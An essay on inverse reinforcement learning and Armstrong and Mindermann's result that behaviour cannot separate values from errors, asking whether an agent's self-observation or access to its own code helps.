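# Whether an agent can separate its own values from its own errors better than an observer can

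## Why behaviour does not separate values from errors

Economists and machine-learning researchers both practise preference inference, which means working out what an agent wants from what it does. In the machine-learning version, inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's actions and searches for a numerical goal that would make those actions sensible. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), who survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Researchers in both fields normally assume that the people they observe are maximising something.

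What a person does depends on what she wants and on the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, but an observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone does not determine which part comes from values and which from errors, and argued that a preference for simple explanations does not settle this either. Their result concerns an outside observer and leaves open whether the agent can separate its own values from its own errors any better. That question is hard to approach without knowing exactly what the observer lacks.

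### Policy, planner and reward function

Take a woman, Maya, who sets her alarm for six every evening, and who switches it off every morning and goes back to sleep.

Her *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives what she does in every situation. For the two situations that matter here, π(evening) = set the alarm and π(morning) = sleep on. The policy also covers situations she will never meet, and it includes what she says, since speaking is an action. A *reward function*, written R, represents what an agent values by assigning each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner*, written p, is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including any skill, biases and mistakes. A *decomposition*, or split, of the policy is a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

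Maya's policy can be split into values and a planner in at least two plausible ways. Perhaps she values being fit, and her planner fails every morning because she is sleepy. Or she values sleep, and her planner fails in the evening, when she misjudges how she will feel at six. Both accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, but they call for different help. A friend who believes the first should put her alarm across the room, while a friend who believes the second should tell her to stop setting it.

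### The theorem and the degenerate decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's position as strong as it can be. Their observer knows the environment and the whole policy perfectly, so further watching has nothing to add. Their Theorem 1 has two halves:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p, and every policy π that p can produce at all, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

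To prove the first half, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Then p(R) = π for every R. The second half only restates what it means for a planner to be able to produce π. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function, though it can rule out some planners. For example, Maya's planner cannot be one that always has her get up when the alarm rings.

Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. After seeing π, an observer's credence in a pair (p, R) should be proportional to P(π | p, R) × P(p, R). The first factor equals 1 for every pair that yields π, so seeing π does not change the odds between any two such pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra premise.

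Because of this ignorance, an assistant that has to act on Maya's behalf can do very badly. Its *regret* under a reward function R is the most reward that any policy could expect to collect, minus the reward its own policy can expect to collect. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, who proved that whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose R is the reward function that permits the worst possible regret. When the assistant's regret under R is added to its regret under −R, the reward it collects cancels out, leaving the best achievable total under R plus the best achievable total under −R. This sum is at least as large as the worst possible regret, so the assistant's regret under either R or −R must be at least half of it.

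Most of the planners that Theorem 1 allows are absurd, and three absurd decompositions matter for what follows. Each is *degenerate*: it puts all the content in the planner or all of it in the reward function, and so says nothing useful about values. They use the reward function 0, which is zero everywhere; the reward function R_π, which gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else; and its negative, −R_π. In Maya's case the numbers are these:

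| Situation and action | Does Maya do it? | 0 | R_π | −R_π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening: set the alarm | yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Evening: leave it off | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Morning: get up | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Morning: sleep on | yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The *indifferent* planner returns π for any input, including 0. Paired with 0, it describes Maya as wanting nothing and simply following her routine. The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest number in the present situation. Given R_π, it sets the alarm in the evening and sleeps on in the morning, which is π. On this account Maya is perfectly rational and wants only to do each thing she does. The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest number. Given −R_π, which is −1 exactly where R_π is 1, it also returns π, but on this account Maya detests everything she does and always picks the action she detests most.

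### How this differs from the older ambiguities

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning knew long before 2018 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the known cases into two classes. *Representational* ambiguity is mostly a matter of units. Multiply all rewards by ten, or add the same bonus everywhere, and an optimal agent acts as before, just as it would if someone quoted its pay in cents instead of dollars. This does no harm. (They also put here the reward function that is constant everywhere, which fits any behaviour.)

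*Experimental* ambiguity comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care about x alone, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the route. Moving the walls settles the question. In one layout, the agent heads for y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four. An experimenter who can set up any environment can recover the reward function to within ε after a number of experiments that grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states. For agents who choose with some randomness, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two environments are typically enough if they differ in the right way.

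Both results depend on the agent optimising. Without that premise, extra environments don't help, because each new observation only reveals more of π, and Theorem 1 already assumes the observer knows all of π. When the grid agent turns towards y, it may value y, or it may equally value only x and have a planner that stops pursuing x after ten steps.

Rawat and Rust point out that when an agent chooses at random, an analyst can always fit its behaviour perfectly by setting the reward equal to log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. This resembles the greedy decomposition, which also rewards the agent for doing whatever it does. If the agent is rational, a change of environment distinguishes the true reward function from log π(a|s), because the two then predict different behaviour. A change of environment cannot distinguish the true reward function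 from R_π in this way, because R_π is based on the complete policy, which already contains what the agent would do in every other environment.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists often have several explanations that fit the same data, and they usually follow Occam's razor and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper was new in its argument about simplicity. In the reports published by NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one referee thought that the theorem had taken little work to adapt from Everitt and colleagues, and that the argument about simplicity was the main contribution.

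The measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of a thing. Armstrong and Mindermann show in two steps that the degenerate decompositions have very short descriptions, even though they look contrived.

In any decomposition (p, R), applying the planner p to the reward R gives the policy π. A few more symbols therefore turn a program for the pair into a program for π, so no decomposition can be much simpler than π itself. Short additions also turn a program for π into each of the degenerate decompositions. Wrapping it in "ignore the input and return π" gives the indifferent planner, and wrapping it in "return 1 if a is what π does in s, otherwise 0" gives the reward R_π. The greedy planner is a loop that finds the action with the largest reward, and two minus signs turn the greedy pair into the anti-greedy one. Each degenerate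 decomposition is therefore only slightly more complex than the simplest possible decomposition, which is the paper's Proposition 7.

Their Proposition 8 concerns sensible decompositions. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of its input and then does what p would do, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two flips cancel. Every decomposition (p, R) therefore has a twin (−p, −R) that produces the same policy from the opposite values and adds only two negations. Suppose the right account of Maya is that she values fitness and fails in the mornings. In the twin account, she loathes fitness, but her planner pursues whatever she loathes, with the same lapse at six o'clock.

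Both propositions depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, and nobody has settled in general what makes a language reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if the constructions just described never add more than c to the complexity of a pair, and they leave the acceptable size of c to intuition. This seems a mild condition, since the greedy planner is a for-loop and a comparison in most ordinary languages.

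Other measures of simplicity are not obviously better. Counting running time as part of complexity does not put the indifferent pair at a disadvantage, because it takes about as long to run as π. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also remain nearly as simple, provided the planner can read the reward function's source code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a pair that uses the indifferent construction in half of the situations and the greedy one in the rest would meet that requirement.

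Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible decomposition, the one that fits human judgements about what is a mistake, is more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this with informal arguments. A sensible decomposition has to specify the extent of each bias. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers shift what they will pay for goods, and a full account of that bias would have to explain why the shift seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and between people within one culture, so choosing one decomposition adds information about whoever chooses it. Nobody has yet found a simple procedure for deriving values from behaviour. The referee who praised the simplicity argument also complained that the submitted version simply assumed the conjecture,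 with constants of unknown size, but raised the paper's score after the authors explained their reasons.

### Whether Occam's razor might suffice after all

A serious objection to the conjecture is that the shortest program for Maya's policy π may itself contain the sensible decomposition. It would reproduce everything she does by storing what she values and running her flawed way of pursuing it. The two propositions are compatible with this. Each degenerate pair contains a program for π, so if the shortest such program contains the sensible pair, the degenerate pairs are all slightly longer than the sensible one. A search that tried the shortest candidates first would then find the sensible pair before any degenerate one.

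The informal arguments do not exclude the supposition either. Human bias is intricate, so the sensible pair is long, but π comes out of the same intricate brain and may be just as long. The pair holds information that π lacks, but so does every particular way of generating π. The search for a recipe has long failed, but physics is unfinished too, and few people conclude that simplicity misleads physicists. The history of the world also splits into laws and initial conditions, and that split has degenerate versions, such as empty initial conditions and a single law that this exact history occurs. If the existence of simple degenerate splits were enough to defeat Occam's razor, it would defeat it in physics as well.

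The best reply starts from the fact that (p, R) determines how far the agent falls short of its own values in every situation. The degenerate pairs make this shortfall zero everywhere, or the same everywhere, while the sensible pair makes it a large and irregular table. A program for the sensible pair must therefore be long enough to generate both π and the table. It can be as short as a program for π alone only if some short calculation derives the table from the shortest program for π. Nobody knows of such a calculation, but the objector supposes that one exists, so the reply makes the objector's supposition look less likely without refuting it. The objection is sound as a criticism of what the paper proves, and the claim that the razor picks the *wrong* decomposition remains a conjecture.

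The parallel with physics is weaker than it looks, though. Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. Someone who preferred this theory to general relativity would lose nothing in practice, because the two make identical predictions. Two accounts of Maya's values also make identical predictions, but an assistant that maximises one of them will treat her very differently from an assistant that maximises the other. Physicists need more than prediction when they ask what would have happened under other conditions, but they can watch the same laws operate from many different starting points. An observer of Maya has only one policy to study, and never sees her planner applied to somebody else's values.

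The objection doesn't rule out the twin with the opposite values either. Under the usual simplicity prior, every extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. If two negations add ten bits, the sensible pair is favoured over its twin by about a thousand to one. But the ten-bit difference depends on the programming language, not on anything we observe about Maya. In another reasonable language, the difference might be a single bit, or the twin might be shorter. Our confidence about whether she loves or loathes being fit would then depend on which language we chose.

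### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a *normative assumption*. It favours one decomposition over another with the same policy, so an observer cannot learn it from behaviour. Everyone who infers preferences makes some assumptions of this kind. The most common one in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, which holds that an agent takes each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. Mistakes are then random slips that average out, but Maya sleeps in every morning. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she values sleep in the mornings. If her sleeping in is a systematic error, the observer will have mistaken it for a preference. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is well known that the field's standard models of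 behaviour are wrong in most applications, and earlier experiments had found that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

How much an observer can recover of a learner's values depends on what the observer assumes about the learner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still finding out which options they value most, such as a viewer trying film genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall against the best available choice approaches zero over time, the observer can work out which choice is best by copying the learner's latest move, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the learner values the alternatives. If the observer assumes instead that the learner acts on its estimates in a noisily rational way, and that those estimates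 converge on the true values, the observer can recover those values too, after fixing a scale for them.

The assumption can also be about the reward function. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players. Because the analysts assumed that a server wants to win the game, they could interpret departures from the best serving strategy as false beliefs about which serves work. When neither the values nor the errors are known in advance, there is much less evidence for telling them apart. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents with limited rationality, or on distinguishing an inability to optimise from an irrational belief.

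The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people routinely judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn by watching behaviour. People also apply such assumptions to their own conduct, but even the order of the questions can change what they report about their own values.

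## What changes when the agent observes its own behaviour

Maya observes all of her own mornings, so she has more evidence about her behaviour than her friends, who see her only now and then. This gives her no advantage over the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, who already knows more about her behaviour than she does.

Theorem 1 describes which pairs (p, R) produce a policy π. An observer appears only in the setup, where Armstrong and Mindermann assume it knows π completely. If Maya takes the observer's place, π and the pairs that produce it stay the same. Her memories don't rule out any of these pairs, because a situation in the theorem can include everything that has happened up to that moment. So π already covers a rule like "set the alarm unless I overslept three times this week". If Maya has an advantage over another observer, it must come from access to something besides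 what she does and would do.

The essay *Normative assumptions* points out that people nevertheless divide their own conduct into values and errors all the time. Their verdicts, however, are not very stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which Slovic and Tversky asked people which answers to a puzzle about gambles were rational, and then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds. Other researchers found that people are partly blind to their own biases. These findings count against taking a person's word about her own rationality, though someone whose verdicts change might still judge better than an outsider. The theorem gives a stronger reason for doubt, because it would apply even to someone whose verdicts never changed.

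Economists face a version of this problem when choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. With a sum of $100, a proposer might think that the responder will accept an offer of c dollars with probability c/(100 − c), which reaches certainty at $50. If she cares only about her own payoff, she expects (100 − c) × c/(100 − c) = c dollars from any offer up to $50, so she offers $50. If she is fair-minded and wants to maximise the product of the two payoffs, she also offers $50. Manski combines two kinds of preference with three kinds of belief, and four of the six resulting types offer an even division. A proposer who knew only that she had offered $50 therefore could not tell whether she was fair-minded.

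Manski also argues that the inferences of both economists and the people making decisions depend on the available data and on their assumptions. He is writing about beliefs about the world, but the same holds when people study their own choices. In another of his examples, young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree will earn them. A researcher who assumes that they take ability into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. A graduate who makes the same assumption when she looks back on her own decision could reach the same wrong conclusion about herself.

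### The tunnel

Suppose an agent often travels between two towns and can go through a tunnel or take a detour. The detour takes t minutes. The tunnel takes 20 minutes, plus another 40 if it is closed and the agent has to wait. A sign at the junction accurately shows the probability of closure, q, so the expected time through the tunnel is 20 + 40q minutes.

An agent that trusted the sign and wanted only to save time would take the tunnel whenever 20 + 40q was less than t. This agent is more reluctant, and takes the tunnel exactly when 38 + 40q is less than t. At a risk of 0.1, for example, the tunnel takes 24 minutes on average, but the agent will drive a 40-minute detour to avoid it. Two decompositions explain the extra 18 minutes:

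- **Split A.** The agent believes the sign, and dislikes being in a tunnel as much as it dislikes 18 minutes of travel. It acts as if the tunnel costs 20 + 40q + 18 = 38 + 40q.
- **Split B.** The agent has no dislike of tunnels and wants only to save time, but it adds 0.45 to every risk it reads. It acts as if the tunnel costs 20 + 40(q + 0.45) = 38 + 40q.

Split B works only for risks up to 0.55, because adding 0.45 to a higher risk would give a probability above 1. Within that range, the two splits give the same choice for every risk and detour. The 18 minutes count as part of the agent's values under split A and as part of its errors under split B.

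Economists have two standard ways of settling such a case, and here they give opposite answers. One is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The agent then cannot be adding 0.45 to anything, so split A must be right. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption, and Manski thinks it is often wildly implausible. The other is to treat the reward function as known, as in the analysis of tennis serves. If travellers want only to save time, the 18 minutes must come from a mistake, as in split B. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because a policy contains much less information than an account of the values and beliefs behind it. For ten situations with two possible actions in each, Rawat and Rust count ten numbers in the policy and 211 in the agent's rewards, its beliefs about what follows each action, and its discounting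 of the future.

### Experiments on oneself

The agent could test which split is right by changing the conditions. Suppose it varies c, the delay that a closure causes, which has been 40 minutes until now, and finds that it always takes the tunnel when 38 + cq is less than t. This fits split A as it stands, but not split B in its original form. With a delay of 80 minutes, a risk of 0.1 and a detour of 55 minutes, the tunnel counts as 46 minutes on split A, so the agent should take it. If the agent instead adds 0.45 to the risk, as in split B, the tunnel seems to take 20 + 80 × 0.55 = 64 minutes, so the agent should take the detour. The agent takes the tunnel, and so learns that it does not add 0.45 to every risk regardless of the delay.

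Split B can survive if the bias changes with the delay. Let b be the amount that the agent adds to the risk. To match the agent's choices, b must satisfy 20 + c(q + b) = 38 + cq, so b = 18/c. The bias has to shrink as the delay grows, and the range of risks over which it works changes too:

| Delay c, in minutes | Cost the agent acts on | Bias that split B needs | Highest risk at which split B works |
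|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 + 20q | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 38 + 40q | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 60 | 38 + 60q | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 90 | 38 + 90q | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 180 | 38 + 180q | 0.10 | 0.90 |

No bias of this kind can explain the agent's choice when delays are under 18 minutes. Even an agent that felt certain of a 10-minute closure would expect the tunnel route to take only 30 minutes, but this agent prefers a 35-minute detour at any risk of closure. Keeping split B would mean attributing another error to the agent, perhaps about how long closures last.

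Split B now looks contrived, because it describes an agent that misreads risks by exactly the amount that makes it look as if it disliked tunnels. Most people would sensibly choose split A instead, but the experiment alone doesn't justify that choice. It refuted one combination of values and planner. The planner that always adds 0.45 to the risk can still fit the choices, for risks up to 0.55, if the agent is indifferent to tunnels when the delay is 40 minutes and likes them by the equivalent of 18 minutes' travel when it is 80 minutes. Rejecting this account means assuming that a liking for tunnels would not depend on how long a closure lasts, which is easy to accept here. If the results had followed 20 + c(q + 0.45) instead, split B would have been the simpler account, and split A would have needed a dislike of tunnels equal to 0.45 minutes for each minute of possible delay. But some travellers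 may really hate exposing themselves to a long delay, however unlikely, and for them that more complicated account would be true.

Another simple account remains besides split A. Perhaps the agent wants only to save time and believes the sign, but plans as if the tunnel took 38 minutes even when it is open. This error is as simple as the dislike and fits every delay, including those under 18 minutes. Showing the agent a clock might not remove the error, because the agent might say "20 minutes" when asked and still use 38 when it chooses a route.

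The split with the opposite values also passes the test. On this account, the agent enjoys every minute on the road, enjoys a tunnel as much as 18 extra minutes, and always picks the option it expects to enjoy less. The tunnel offers 38 + cq minutes' worth of enjoyment and the detour offers t, so the agent takes the tunnel exactly when 38 + cq is less than t. The same bias fits the agent's choices however the delay, the risk or the detour changes. An agent that rejects split B because its bias must keep changing therefore can't reject this split for the same reason.

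Like an outsider's experiments, all of these only reveal more of π, and an outsider with the same records would learn just as much. Years of ordinary commuting are even less useful than experiments. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a limit that holds even for agents who choose well, by the field's standard model, and whose surroundings never change. Suppose the agent's reward gains any bonus Φ(s) for being in a situation s, minus the discounted bonus that it can expect in the next situation. Along any route these added terms cancel, apart from a starting amount that is the same whatever the agent does, so its choices stay the same. No amount of data from those surroundings can therefore show whether the bonuses are part of its reward function.

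A better experiment would have the agent choose a route for a parcel, with nobody on board and only the delivery time at stake. If it uses the tunnel whenever 20 + 40q is less than t, most people would conclude that it reads the sign correctly and avoids tunnels on its own journeys because it dislikes them. If it still acts on 38 + 40q, they would conclude that it misjudges tunnels. Both conclusions assume that an error would carry over to parcels and a dislike would not. But fear might inflate the agent's estimate of the risk only when the agent itself will be in the tunnel. The error would then not affect its choices for parcels, and the agent would mistake it for a dislike.

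Machine-learning researchers have tried something similar as outside observers. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes an attempt to learn a demonstrator's planner from data instead of assuming a particular bias. Learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. However, the method needed an approximate planner that a neural network could adjust, and the approximation lost more accuracy than the learning gained. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early project of this kind and point out that it assumes either that the planner is close to noisily rational or that the program can first study planners with known rewards.

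Goals can be separated from false beliefs when the right model of choice is available. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), two simulated people want a robot to reach the same goal but have very different beliefs about how it can get there, so they disagree about which short stretches of its path are better. The method recovers the same reward function from both. It assumes, correctly in this case, that each person scores a stretch by the reward along it plus their own estimate of the reward still to come, and then chooses between stretches by score, with some randomness. To do the same for itself, our traveller would need an equally correct model of how it chooses, which it cannot get from its choices.

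### Why a wrong account of oneself can last

An agent's wrong beliefs about the road usually get it into trouble. If it thought the detour took ten minutes, it would arrive late and find out. A mistake about its own values need not have any such effect. Whatever process compares 38 + 40q with t will go on choosing routes, regardless of where the agent thinks the 18 minutes come from. Suppose split A is true and the agent believes split B. It will still use split B to predict its own choice correctly every morning. Even if it believed that it loved delays and always chose against its own values, it would drive the same routes and never be surprised.

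Surprise at its own behaviour can correct an agent's account of itself only if that account predicts the wrong behaviour. The agent that believed it always added 0.45 to the risk mispredicted what it would do at a delay of 80 minutes, so it could discover the mistake. An agent that assumes the bias is 18/c predicts its behaviour correctly, so it is not surprised.

The mistake starts to do harm if the agent tries to improve itself. Believing split B, it might subtract 0.45 from its supposed estimates, and so take the tunnel whenever 20 + 40q is less than t. On a day with a risk of 0.1 and a 30-minute detour, it now takes the tunnel, which lasts 24 minutes on average. If split B is true, it has gained 6 minutes. If split A is true, it has saved 6 minutes but accepted something it dislikes as much as losing 18 minutes, so it is worse off by the equivalent of 12 minutes. It can't tell from its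 behaviour alone which has happened. If it keeps using the tunnel, it may be enjoying the extra time or stubbornly following a bad resolution. If it gives up, it may have respected its real values or slipped back into an old error. How the journey feels, which is not part of its behaviour, might be better evidence.

For some agents, a self-description has more influence than this. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems represent themselves, argues that self-models cause behaviour. In its experiments, telling a language model to identify with its weights, for example, or with a single conversation could change its actions as much as giving it a different goal. A model that described itself as a poor judge of risk might then start to act like one, making an initially false description accurate. The experiments did not test whether a model can separate its values from its errors, though.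 If a description changes the policy from π to some π′, the theorem applies to π′ in the same way. The new policy still has one split on which the added caution is a mistake and another on which it is something the model values.

### Predicting oneself and saying what one values

An agent that knows the rule 38 + 40q < t can predict all of its choices at the tunnel. To say what it values, it also has to decide whether the 18 minutes reflect a dislike or a mistake. People often get by with prediction alone. Someone who knows that he will eat any biscuits in the house can stop buying them, or buy more, without deciding whether the habit is a weakness. The essay *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* describes language models as agents that predict themselves, and its notions of action and goal do not require a well-defined reward function.

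An agent can also predict its own behaviour badly and, on one view, still be right about its values. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* describes an agent with an anchoring bias. A random number that the agent has just seen raises or lowers the price it puts on an object. The agent's model of its own future behaviour leaves out this effect, so its predictions are wrong. The essay suggests that this could still be the correct model of the agent's values, and proposes to define an agent's reward function as the one that the agent models itself as having. The random number's effect would then be a bias, because the agent's model of itself does not include it.

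This proposal is attractive, but it adds a normative assumption that could fail, as the tunnel example shows. Suppose that on Sunday the agent plans its week and expects to take the tunnel whenever it is quicker on average. On Monday it acts on 38 + 40q as usual. If Sunday's model gives its true values, it wants only to save time, and the 18 minutes are an error. But an agent that really dislikes tunnels might make the same plan on Sunday because, at home, it forgets how much it dislikes them. The omission would then be a mistake in the self-model, and the proposal would treat that mistake as a fact about what the agent wants.

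In a stronger example from the essay, the agent sometimes knows in advance that seeing the number will affect it, and whenever it knows this, it acts to stop its later self from seeing the number. Blocking the number is itself an action and so part of the policy, which means that it fits more than one split. On the split that seems natural, the agent opposes the influence, which is therefore a bias. On others, the agent doesn't object to anchoring and simply prefers not to see numbers. Maya does something similar when she sets an alarm to get her later self out of bed. This shows that sleeping in is an error only if we assume that she has a better view of her values when she plans in the evening, and on one plausible account of her, the evening is when she is mistaken.

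### How much of itself an agent can model

So far the agent has known its policy as well as the theorem's observer does, but a real agent may know it less well than an outside observer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives one reason. If such an agent modelled its world in every detail, it would have to model itself too, and that self-model would fill all of the agent's memory. An outside observer with enough memory does not face this limit.

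The limit applies to complete models. A short description can still be accurate about part of an agent's behaviour. For example, the rule 38 + 40q < t covers every choice at the tunnel. But the theorem's π includes situations that the agent has never met or thought about, and a short rule may not cover them all.

A self-prediction can also interfere with the behaviour it predicts. *Embedded Agency* considers an agent that does the opposite of whatever a predictor tells it. A predictor can be right about this agent only by keeping the prediction from it. An outside observer can do that and be right every time. An agent predicting itself can't, so a sufficiently contrary agent can't accurately predict its own next move.

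Even an agent with no tendency to defy predictions about itself can run into trouble by knowing what it will do. Suppose it has to choose between $5 and $10, and it evaluates each option by asking what it should expect given that it takes that option. If it is already certain that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero, and its calculation for the $5 requires dividing by zero. One remedy discussed in the survey is to keep the agent partly ignorant of its own policy, using a rule that makes it choose differently whenever it becomes too sure of its next action. An observer can know the policy completely without affecting any of the agent's decisions.

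A program can get around part of the size problem with quining, a standard technique that lets it refer to its own source code without storing an ever larger copy. But unlike an ideal reasoner, which would see all the consequences of the code at once, a real agent has to work them out and may not have time. Still, the code contains information that a list of actions leaves out, because two programs can make the same choices by different calculations.

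## What an agent can learn from its own code

Suppose the traveller in the tunnel example is a program that can read its own source code. Theorem 1 does not cover this evidence, because it concerns only what follows from the policy π. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong lists direct access to a person's internal models as one way to find out what she wants. But an agent can have all of its code and still not know what the parts mean.

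### Three levels of access

Armstrong's essay *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. With *black-box* access, one can run the agent in any environment and record what it does, which yields its policy. With *white-box* access, one can also follow its algorithm. A commenter on the essay compares this to stepping through a program in a debugger after someone has replaced every variable and function name with a random string. With *structured white-box* access, one also has correct labels for the algorithm's parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

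Complete access to one level gives complete knowledge of that level but not of the next. A policy does not determine an algorithm, if only because one can always add calculations that don't affect the output. Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity works well for inferring the algorithm from the policy. An agent that can read its own source code can skip this inference because it already has the algorithm. But it still has to get from the algorithm to the labels, and Armstrong argues that simplicity fails there for the same reasons as in his paper with Mindermann.

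He suggests that people have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box access to one another. We see what others do and use our theory of mind to label their internal states, such as "fear" when a speaker freezes on stage, but we know almost nothing about the algorithm that produces the behavior. A program reading its own code knows the algorithm but doesn't have these labels for its parts.

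### Two programs for Alice

Armstrong uses a poker player in *Figuring out what Alice wants* and its companion essays to show how much depends on the labels. Alice holds four tens, and only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She can call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards, or fold, which gives him the pot. She may want money, or she may want Bob and hope that winning the pot will put him in a good mood.

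Her program computes x = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₂ and compares x with 0.5. The number h₁ depends on the cards Alice can see, and is high when her hand would beat most others. The number h₂ depends on Bob's manner, and falls as he looks more confident. The weight a determines how much each counts. Suppose that h₁ is 0.99 and h₂ is 0.2. Then four versions of the program behave as follows:

| Weight a | x | Rule | Action | Natural reading |
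|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | call if x > 0.5 | call | wants money, expects to win |
| 0 | 0.2 | call if x > 0.5 | fold | wants money, expects to lose |
| 1 | 0.99 | call if x < 0.5 | fold | wants Bob, expects to win |
| 0 | 0.2 | call if x < 0.5 | call | wants Bob, expects to lose |

Someone who sees Alice fold in poker can't tell whether she is trying to save her money or to let Bob win the pot. Alice can apparently find out by checking whether her code contains ">" or "<".

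This works only if x is her estimate of the chance of winning, which the formula doesn't guarantee. Perhaps Alice thinks Bob is a habitual bluffer and takes his confidence as a sign of weak cards. A low h₂ then means that she will probably win. The program in the second row, which looked like it was folding to save money, now folds a hand it expects to win, so it seems to want Bob rather than money. The code is the same under both readings. If the programmer named the variable "P_win", that records only the programmer's opinion, and renaming it "P_lose" would not change any decision.

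A better clue is how h₂ changes with experience. Suppose the program looks at Bob's cards after each hand and lowers h₂ for any manner that went with strong cards. Then h₂ follows Alice's real chances, and the bluffing explanation is hard to defend. Connections to the rest of the program also help. In the word game Codenames, a player has to guess which word a teammate's one-word clue refers to. Suppose a program's map of the teammate's associations gets worse with every round. The program could be losing on purpose, but a mistaken map is the more natural explanation if the map belongs to a larger model of the teammate that the program uses whenever it deals with him and that is otherwise right about him.

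Both clues rely on a premise about what beliefs are, for example that they are the parts of an agent that experience tends to correct. Armstrong accepts that some such premise is necessary. He says looking inside the algorithm gets around the theorem, but only with the normative assumption that what an agent marks as better or worse in its own models corresponds to what it really prefers. A critic replied in the essay's comments that the agent must also know which models and marks are its own. If Alice's program contains a model of Bob, her code includes an entry that marks losing as bad, but that entry records Bob's preference, not hers.

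### Where the code keeps the 18 minutes

The tunnel agent acts as if the tunnel cost 38 + 40q minutes, and its behaviour does not show whether 18 of those minutes come from a dislike or a mistake. At least three programs would produce this behaviour:

| Program | How it reaches 38 + 40q | Natural reading of the 18 |
|---|---|---|
| A | computes 20 + 40q, then adds 18 from a table of costs, under "tunnel" | a dislike |
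| B | its risk estimator returns q + 18/40, which it multiplies by 40 and adds to 20 | a bias |
| C | computes 20 + 40q, then adds 18 on the line before the comparison with t | unclear |

If the estimator in program B never checks that its output is between 0 and 1, the three programs make the same choice at every risk and for every detour. No experiment on the road with a 40-minute delay could then tell them apart, but an agent that reads its own code can see immediately which program it is running.

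An agent that finds program A will conclude that it dislikes tunnels, especially if the table also lists things like tolls. One that finds program B will conclude that it exaggerates the danger of a closure. An agent that finds program C learns little, because the extra line could be a dislike coded in an odd place, a safety margin, or a mistake about how long the tunnel takes.

The natural readings of A and B are also uncertain. The 18 in the agent's cost table might be a forecast it saved after once losing 18 minutes in a queue. It would then be an out-of-date belief stored where one would expect a dislike. In program B, a posted risk of 0.8 makes the estimator return 1.25, which cannot be a probability. The agent could decide that its estimator is crude or that the number was never an estimate.

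### Moving the labels

The doubt can extend to which parts of the code are beliefs and which are preferences. In Armstrong's diagram of a simple agent, information flows into a belief module and a preference module, and both feed an action selector. The two modules have the same arrows going in and out, so the diagram still fits if we swap their labels. Swapping them in program A leaves the arithmetic unchanged, but the cost table becomes a belief that an open tunnel delays travellers by an extra 18 minutes. The risk estimator becomes a preference, a dislike of signs with high numbers on them, in which each additional 0.1 is as bad as 4 minutes of travel.

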